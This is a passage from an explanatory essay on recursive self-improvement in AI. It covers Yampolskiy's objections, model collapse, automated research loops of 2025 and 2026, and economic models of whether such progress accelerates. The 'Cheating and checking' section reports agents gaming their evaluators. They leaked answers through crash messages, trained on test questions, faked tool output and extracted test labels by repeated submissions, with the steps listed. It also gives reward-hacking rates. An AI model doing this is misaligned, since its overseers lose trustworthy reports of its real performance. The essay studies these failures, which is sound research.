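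Yampolskiy also describes a version of the objection based on understanding. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a program may become harder for itself to understand as it gets more intelligent. This could well slow the program down, but improvement doesn't require complete understanding. BASF's chemists, for example, found a good ammonia catalyst without knowing how it worked.

He offers a short proof that self-improvement is impossible. If a program can write a successor that solves a problem, it could already solve the problem by writing the successor, so it hasn't improved. The proof works only if "can solve" includes problems the program might eventually solve. By that standard, a small child can already do calculus. The dispute about RSI is about how soon a system gains an ability and how many attempts it needs, which the proof doesn't address.

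### The compiler analogy

The writer Ted Chiang has compared self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler produces instructions that run quickly. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can also translate its own source code.

Suppose programmers write the source code for a better compiler and translate it with their old one. The result, A, produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old compiler made it. They then use A to translate the same source code again and get B, which produces the same fast programs and is fast itself. If they translate the source code once more with B, they get another copy of B and no further gain, because A and B follow the same rules and differ only in speed, so they turn the same source code into the same instructions.

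Yampolskiy gives a looser version, in which a code-optimising program repeatedly optimises itself. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. These figures are only illustrative.

As the analogy shows, doing the same job faster isn't the same as doing it better. However, a compiler must preserve what a program does, so it can't add an idea that the programmer left out. An AI system that writes new source code doesn't have this restriction. It can invent a new way to optimise programs, but then it has to find out whether it works.

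EURISKO did this on a small scale. It found that a fast way of comparing two items in its programming language could sometimes replace a slower one, and it tried the substitution throughout its own code. Most of the substitutions introduced bugs, but a few made it faster. Chiang's compiler never introduces such bugs because it only makes changes that preserve what a program does, which is also why compiling itself a second time brings no further improvement.

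### Training on one's own output

Modern language models can also write the text on which the next model trains. If each new model trains only on such text, the models tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Suppose 1% of the sentences in a language are about beekeeping, and a model learns the frequency of each subject exactly. It then writes 100 sentences, and its successor learns only from those. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model will write about beekeeping. Each generation can lose subjects by chance and can't regain them, so after enough generations only one is left. A larger sample slows this loss but doesn't prevent it.

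Real models don't copy frequencies so exactly, but experiments show a similar decline. In the best-known ones, published by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, each model trained entirely or mostly on text from the previous one. The models did much better when a tenth of the original human text stayed in the training set. Zhang and colleagues also cite a more pessimistic result from Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of generated data can stop a model from improving as the training set grows. That result assumes the share stays fixed and nobody filters the generated data for quality.

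Filtering changes the outcome. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of hard problems correctly, and its successor trains on its answers. Without a filter, 70% of the training examples are wrong. Now add a checker that accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten. Out of 100 answers it accepts 30 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so 81% of the new training set is correct. In general, the correct share is

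pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of correct answers before filtering, a is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a equals b, the share is still p, however many answers the model writes. The filter helps only if a is larger than b, meaning that the checker can tell right from wrong better than by chance.

The collapse results apply to loops in which nothing separates good output from bad, so they don't rule out self-improvement. A software test, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment can separate the two, because its result doesn't depend on how the model rates its own output.

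The program may even contain its own checker. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy, so a program can practise factoring with no outside help. Mathematics and chess have exact rules that a computer can store, so a program can get much better at both without learning anything new about the world.

Language models are better at checking their work against explicit requirements, one at a time, than at checking their own reasoning. One study that Chen and colleagues review found that models mostly failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. In another study, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency and style, but the gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. The models moved the text towards what they would have written themselves,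 whether or not the draft needed it.

### What the evaluator can detect

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work. They find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator is strongest. The formula for filtering would predict this, since a loop can improve only what its evaluator can detect.

A program that modifies itself can get worse in ways its evaluator misses. Yampolskiy warns that small bugs which don't affect the score could build up over many generations until the program fails. Most changes also involve a trade-off. If one version of a program is better at chess and another is better at poker, somebody has to decide how much each game matters before either version counts as an improvement. For a system meant to be generally intelligent, that decision covers thousands of abilities, some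 of which the people or programs judging it may be unable to assess.

Outside tests have limits too. According to Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, EURISKO worked on chip design by proposing a device, simulating how it would behave and judging the result. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. A computer could check that many because it only had to simulate them, but a simulation contains only what its programmers put into it. Lenat observed that a discovery program with a simulator based on Newton's physics might come up with Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. To get further, it would need measurements of something Newton's laws don't predict correctly, such as the orbit of Mercury.

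## What automated research loops achieved in 2025 and 2026

EURISKO introduced a bug whenever it modified its own control code. Modern language models write working code far more often, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers used them to build research loops, automated systems that propose, run and judge many attempts in succession.

### One loop, step by step

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch, a program small enough to describe in full. An AI agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. One file prepares the training text and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. Another holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything there. A person writes the agent's instructions in a separate file. The loop runs like this:

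1. The agent reads the training code and the earlier results, then proposes a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra layer.
2. It edits the code and trains the model for five minutes.
3. The measuring code scores the model on text it hasn't seen.
4. If the score is the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. The agent starts again from the version that survived.

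The score is the number of bits the model needs for each byte of text, and lower is better. If the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/2, that piece takes one bit, and at 1/4 it takes two. Every attempt gets the same five minutes, so the agent can't improve its score just by training for longer. But a change that helps only in long training runs will look like a failure. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, one graphics processor gets through about 12 attempts an hour.

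Karpathy left the agent running for two days on a training program he had already tuned by hand. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reports. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, the time that model needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On average, each improvement took about 35 experiments to find and saved about 0.6%.

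A blind search of 700 attempts would set only about seven records. The comparison is loose, as it was with AIDE², because the agent started from a good design. Running the same loop with random edits would show how much the agent's choices added.

The share of attempts that succeed also depends on the starting point. In another of Karpathy's runs, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch to speed up a program that processes web templates. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports 93 saved changes from around 120 experiments. Some of the 93 may belong to the same improvement, but Lütke's program probably also had more room to improve than Karpathy's.

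The important test for recursive self-improvement is whether the improved system is better at producing the next improvement. Autoresearch doesn't pass this test, because the small model it improved took no part in the research. A much larger commercial model proposed the changes, and that model was unchanged after two days, though it had a longer record of results to read.

### Improving the computers that train the model

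Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better algorithms in a similar way, but it keeps a population of programs instead of only the best one. Gemini models propose edits, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each result. A program slightly worse than the best can stay in the population, which helps when finding a better design requires building on a worse one first. A search on one problem can involve thousands of proposals.

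Some of the problems AlphaEvolve worked on came from Google's own operations. Chen and colleagues list faster matrix multiplication routines, better data-centre scheduling and simpler chip circuits among the results. They call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. Google DeepMind reported that the scheduling method recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity and that one of the faster routines cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

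This loop is closed, because Gemini proposes algorithms that help to train the next Gemini, but each pass brings only a small gain. A 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, and even if Google spent the saving on more training, the model would be only very slightly better at proposing algorithms. People also chose each problem and specified how to score it.

Later systems work more directly on AI training. Chen and colleagues describe POISE, which searches for new algorithms for training language models. A better algorithm could affect the next model's abilities as well as its cost.

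### Agents that rewrite agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to a coding agent's own code. Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia borrowed the method from evolution (Sakana AI, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*). In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. A version doesn't have to be the best to enter the archive, because further rewrites of a mediocre agent sometimes produce an excellent one.

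Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in published software, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same. The gains came from changes to the harness, the code around the model that gives it tools and controls what it reads.

This system comes closest of those described here to Good's idea, because the agent that gets better also writes the next version. In the developers' tests, the full system did better than a variant in which the original agent made all the changes. This is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, although full runs were too expensive to repeat many times. This result may not extend far beyond programming, where an agent needs much the same skill to do the task as to rewrite itself.

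AIDE² rewrites agents that do AI research. In eight days, its seven accepted rewrites raised an agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Comparing eight days with two years overstates the speedup, because Srikanth and colleagues started from a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent, which already had a working search method, and used the engineers' best agent to propose the rewrites. About 60% of the gain only brought the new agent level with the engineers' agent.

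The improvements carried over to new tasks. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. In one of them, the task was to improve a physics-based weather model, although none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics. An agent from the middle of the run and the final agent each found the same kind of improvement in all of its three trials, while the engineers' agent found a comparable one at most once.

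Several of the rewrites changed how the agent chooses its attempts. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites of a solution. Every five steps, it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history. This makes the text for each step 7 to 50 times shorter and leaves money for more attempts.

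Other changes were useless. One rule penalised solutions whose high scores looked like luck, but it never changed which solution the agent picked. Srikanth and colleagues admit they don't know which parts of the final agent matter. They also don't know whether it is a better improver, since the ignition test was inconclusive and a decisive version would have cost too much.

### Loops that train other models

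Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

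In this test, the newer system was better at a job that helps to build its successors. But Anthropic's staff, working with earlier AI models, produced Mythos Preview through the company's ordinary development process, and the test doesn't show how much Claude's earlier work contributed. A factor of 52 on one small program also doesn't mean that research goes 52 times faster.

Anthropic's other experiment had a less familiar goal. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study whether a weak model can train a strong one without passing on its mistakes. The measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

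share recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60% and a strong model would score 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings and code. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

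The agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. Without that, they converged on a few popular ideas. They also did better without a fixed workflow, because they could test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run. In development runs, an agent could read the training log of a failed attempt, fix the setting that had caused the failure and try again. A search based only on the final score might have abandoned the idea. Yin and colleagues' model of repeated failure leaves out this kind of learning from the causes of failure.

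The results were weaker in other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another successful method worked only on mathematics. The researchers then tried one of the methods in Anthropic's production training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. This method had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but here it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to extract the larger model's judgements. The agents stayed the same throughout, so the project didn't make them better at producing further improvements.

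A-Evolve-Training went further towards automating a whole stage of AI development. Chen and colleagues report that it ran the later training of a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for several weeks without human involvement. In each of four rounds, it changed the data and the training recipe, launched runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had set the goal and the range of changes it could make, and the score doesn't show that the resulting model could run the loop better.

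Other attempts at similar work went badly. In PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, the best run reached only 23% of the human baseline on average, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In NanoGPT-Bench, as summarised by Backlist, agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made over months on a small language model's training code. They mostly adjusted numerical settings. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search over NanoGPT training in which agents beat the human baseline. Results depend heavily on the baseline and on how much searching the agents can do.

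| Loop | Attempts | Gain | What stayed fixed | Better at the next improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | About 700, of which 20 kept | 11% less time to match GPT-2 | The agent, its instructions and the score | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands of proposals for a problem | Includes 1% less training time for Gemini | The evaluator for each problem | Very slightly, through cheaper training |
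| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | The language model, the tests and parts of the search | Probably, for programming |
| AIDE² | 99, of which seven kept | 0.703 to 0.778 on its own tasks | The language models, the outer agent and the rule for keeping rewrites | Inconclusive |
| Weak-to-strong project | 800 agent-hours | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two people | The agents, the problem and the score | No |

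### Cheating and checking

A loop keeps any change that raises the score, even one that exploits a flaw in the evaluator. The Meta-Agent Challenge gives AI systems a day to build a working agent. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one system that wrote a program designed to crash so that the error messages would reveal the correct answers, then submitted those answers. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had already trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine faked the output of its tools.

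The agents in the weak-to-strong project couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions and receive a score. They used this to extract answers:

1. Find the five questions with the most uncertain predictions.
2. For each one, submit both possible answers while leaving all the other predictions unchanged.
3. Keep whichever answer gave the higher score.

On coding problems, agents bypassed the weak supervisor by running the programs to check whether they worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues chose the dataset that was hardest to cheat on for the main experiment, but unlimited scoring may still have inflated the 97% result.

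A loop can select changes that scored well by luck, even when no agent cheats. If 700 changes have no effect and their scores randomly follow a bell curve, the best will still score about three standard deviations above the average. Some of the weak-to-strong agents exploited this by training with many random starting numbers and keeping the best result. The remedy is to test the selected changes on something the search did not use. Karpathy in effect did this when he applied his 20 changes to a larger model. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, built such a check into a version of autoresearch for economic forecasting.

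The structure of a codebase can also prevent cheating. In a Weco experiment presented at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), agents built fraud detectors in two versions of the same codebase. One version passed the training and test data to the same function, and information about the test data leaked into training 13 times in 18 runs. The stricter version passed only the training data to the part that learns, and there were no leaks in 18 runs.

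*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly, but AIDE² is a partial counterexample. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on 38 combinations of chip code and training program, and found reward hacking in 55% of them with the starting agent and 32% with the final one. The difference is only nine cases, so luck may explain part of it. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one of them crashed. This repair was welcome, but the same ability to change the script could let an agent weaken it.

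Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) argue that evaluators must keep improving along with the systems they test, and have built a loop that improves both. This could stop agents from exploiting a flaw in a fixed evaluator, but an evaluator that shares an agent's mistakes will approve them. A result from A-Evolve-Training is somewhat encouraging. Partway through its run, the system detected that changes were raising its internal score but not the external one, and it began to treat unusually high internal scores as a warning.

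Careful checking is also the most expensive part of these loops. AIDE² had to run each new agent several times on every task, so Srikanth and colleagues used a powerful model to write proposals and a cheaper one in the agents being tested. If checking takes 90% of the budget, making proposals free would save only 10%.

### Research without a score

In all these loops, people had chosen a problem with a measurable result. Much AI research begins without one, and Kirgis and colleagues tried to test this kind of work in the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio described.

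They took a central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for computing. The human authors then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

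The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but the engineering went well. The agents repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected technical errors to stop the agents. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

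The agents were much worse at dealing with failure. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that the kind of solution it had looked for did not exist, an inference the reviewer called "a huge leap".

Rejecting ideas quickly can discard good ones. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and 5% of bad ideas pass a test. If only 30% of good ideas pass, an idea that fails still has a 42% chance of being good. If 90% of good ideas pass, that chance drops to about 10%. The agents ran small, weak tests on artificial or hand-picked data and treated the failures as conclusive.

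The agents set up AI reviewers to judge their own drafts. In about 15 rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded to these warnings by adding caveats and making smaller claims. This might mean that AI is better at judging research than at doing it, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything.

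More resources probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but the research had similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues also made a direct, if informal, attempt to have AI improve a research agent. They asked Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to study the failures in earlier trial runs and then improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

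Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and the instructions required a paper even if the agent found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These are good reasons not to generalise far, but the papers were bad enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected them too. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study is evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, not of a permanent limit.

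It is also unclear how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from incremental work, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be needed to speed up AI development. If Anthropic is right, agents with poor judgement could still contribute a lot, provided people choose the problems.

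AI models' research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the answers with the human choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but they are still useful for comparing one model with another.

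Judging whole projects seems harder. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. The models were consistently too optimistic. A loop that used them to choose projects would spend much of its budget on bad ones.

### What the 2026 surveys conclude

Surveys generally find much more evidence that agents have improved than that the systems that improve them have become better at doing so. Liu and colleagues warn that rising scores can't establish recursive self-improvement unless researchers also test the system making the improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026), by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies don't yet establish unrestricted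 or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Chen and colleagues regard A-Evolve-Training as the published system closest to a fully closed loop, even though people set its objective. They suggest that mature self-improving systems may consist of a growing set of tested procedures around a model whose ability grows much more slowly. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² fit that description, but only because their designers kept the language model fixed, so neither can show what would happen if the model improved too. AI companies are the most likely to have tried this, and Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish.

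## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The research loops of 2025 and 2026 didn't settle whether one improvement makes the next one easier. Economists have looked for evidence in the longer history of research. They estimate how much extra research each improvement needed, then ask what would happen if AI did the research.

### The growth equation

Most of this work starts from an equation that Charles Jones, the economist behind the recipe model, published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it reads

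progress = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency. If new software does the same job with half the computation, A has doubled. Progress is how much A rises in a year, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time sometimes try the same idea, so doubling their number usually produces less than twice the progress. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress.

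The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by 29%. In the models of blind search, improvements become rarer as the design gets better, so β should normally be positive.

Human researchers can therefore keep up steady growth only if there are more and more of them. AI could change this, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research as well as people would, then L = CA, where C is the available computing power. Replacing L in the equation gives

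progress = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) if C stays fixed. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns parameter. When research effort grows exponentially, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.

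Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Swapping the values of λ and β shows how much depends on which is larger:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |

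Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They would take ten years at a constant pace and take 7.5 years with r = 1.2, so progress speeds up, but gradually. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where explosive growth just above the threshold could take many decades to show.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is harder to measure than r. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last.

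In the accelerating case, the equation also makes efficiency infinite after about 15 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since something the equation leaves out would prevent it. He also shows that growth can accelerate without efficiency ever becoming infinite. If progress were proportional to A log A instead of a power of A, efficiency would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Economists use powers of A because they are convenient, and no experiment has shown that AI research follows one.

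### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is the main source of estimates of r. The simplest method divides the growth rate of results by the growth rate of research effort. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. A fuller statistical analysis gives 0.25.

Economy-wide data would rule out a software explosion if AI followed the same pattern, but Erdil and colleagues found that these data barely show that research affects productivity at all. Research and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

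Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish the number of tests completed each day. Research effort can therefore be measured almost directly by counting attempts, which is rare. Erdil and colleagues compared those counts with Stockfish's efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With their values for λ and β, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last if the program could do its own research. The data are also compatible with a true value of r slightly above 1.

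Stockfish also shows how misleading the simple method can be. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The division works only when both quantities have been growing steadily for long enough, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

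For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had very little data. They knew that efficiency in computer vision had doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and they combined this with broad assumptions about λ and β. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises their software estimates as roughly 1.25. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), earlier estimates give a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models.

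Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI can do all of AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, say that Eth and Davidson's paper and their own both draw heavily on the 2024 estimates. Agreement between these papers therefore adds little evidence. The evidence puts r for software somewhere around 1, so a small error in the estimate could reverse the conclusion about whether progress would accelerate.

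### While people still do part of the research

A value of r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI does all the research. In July 2026 the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists, released a report on what happens before then. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more general condition, which amounts to

r × x > 1

where x is the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI does all the research, x is 1, since 1% more efficiency means 1% more AI researchers. While people do much of the work, x is usually smaller. But x can exceed 1 if better software also makes each AI researcher more capable.

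The estimate of r comes from dividing growth rates. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The estimate of x uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many AI tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point.

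The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% for each of those points. At 15% per point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. It also applies only to people's work, while research depends on computing power too. For both reasons, the true gain per point is probably below 9%.

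The value of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency that range from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold, for the whole development process. If the tenfold estimate is right and inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold is a gain of 7% per point, which the reported 9% exceeds. With 2.5-fold growth, r is 0.83 and the threshold rises to 18%. They also calculated r using the same division that gave an answer almost three times too high for Stockfish.

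So the calculation doesn't establish that AI progress is below the threshold, but it shows which measurements would settle this. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither early model could do useful research.

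### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Another weakness of the growth equation is that it counts research labour but not experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If a million AI researchers had to share today's computers, most might just wait to run experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, compute stays fixed, and labour grows 100-fold. If σ is 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold, and if σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

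The value of σ can change the answer. When σ is above 1, growth is still explosive if λ exceeds β. When σ is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by labour's share of the research. With equal shares, λ = 0.6 becomes 0.3, so the accelerating case in the table no longer meets the condition. When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case even a fixed team of human researchers would progress explosively, which nobody has observed.

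Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for its purposes. Under that assumption, if σ is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company should use about 20% more compute per employee. They estimated the strength of this response from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

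In the first of two models, the inputs are labour and raw computing power. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even more than the relative price fell. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.

In the second model, research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. The companies paid for the experiments anyway, as if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10. σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

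The two models use the same data and differ only in their assumption about what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. The second has the more realistic starting point, but the data suit it less well. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

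Later evidence makes the assumption look doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That makes experiment compute nine times training compute, rather than a third of it. The categories may not match exactly, and a constant error wouldn't affect σ. But if estimates for one company in one year differ by a factor of 27, it is hard to trust that the ratio stayed the same for a decade.

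The practical question is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and past progress gives some reason to doubt it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms made early training about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. An AI company with a fixed amount of compute might therefore invent excellent algorithms but lack the compute to use them.

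The best reply is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

A company could test substitution directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring how much each team achieved. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that replaces some of the people with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling both would help a great deal but doubling either alone would help very little, σ is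 low.

Companies can also increase their compute. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. In the Elasticity Institute's model, this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can cause acceleration even if neither could alone. The revenue loop is slower because it requires building factories and data centres.

### What the sceptics say

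In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that self-improving AI is unlikely to bring a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. He cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

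This example supports Thorstad less than it appears to. Research grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, over 43 years in which the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. The method is crude, but even an error as large as the one for Stockfish would leave r above 1. This r never produced an explosion because chips can't do chip research by themselves. Still, the example shows that a field can have steeply diminishing returns and meet the condition for acceleration. Thorstad is right that β is positive, but the dispute is about whether β is larger than λ.

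Thorstad's argument about how long acceleration would last is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the idea that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionately more intelligent machine, citing how much Alan Turing achieved compared with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Estimates of r have the same limitation, because they describe improvements researchers have already made, and the next ten doublings may not be like the last ten.

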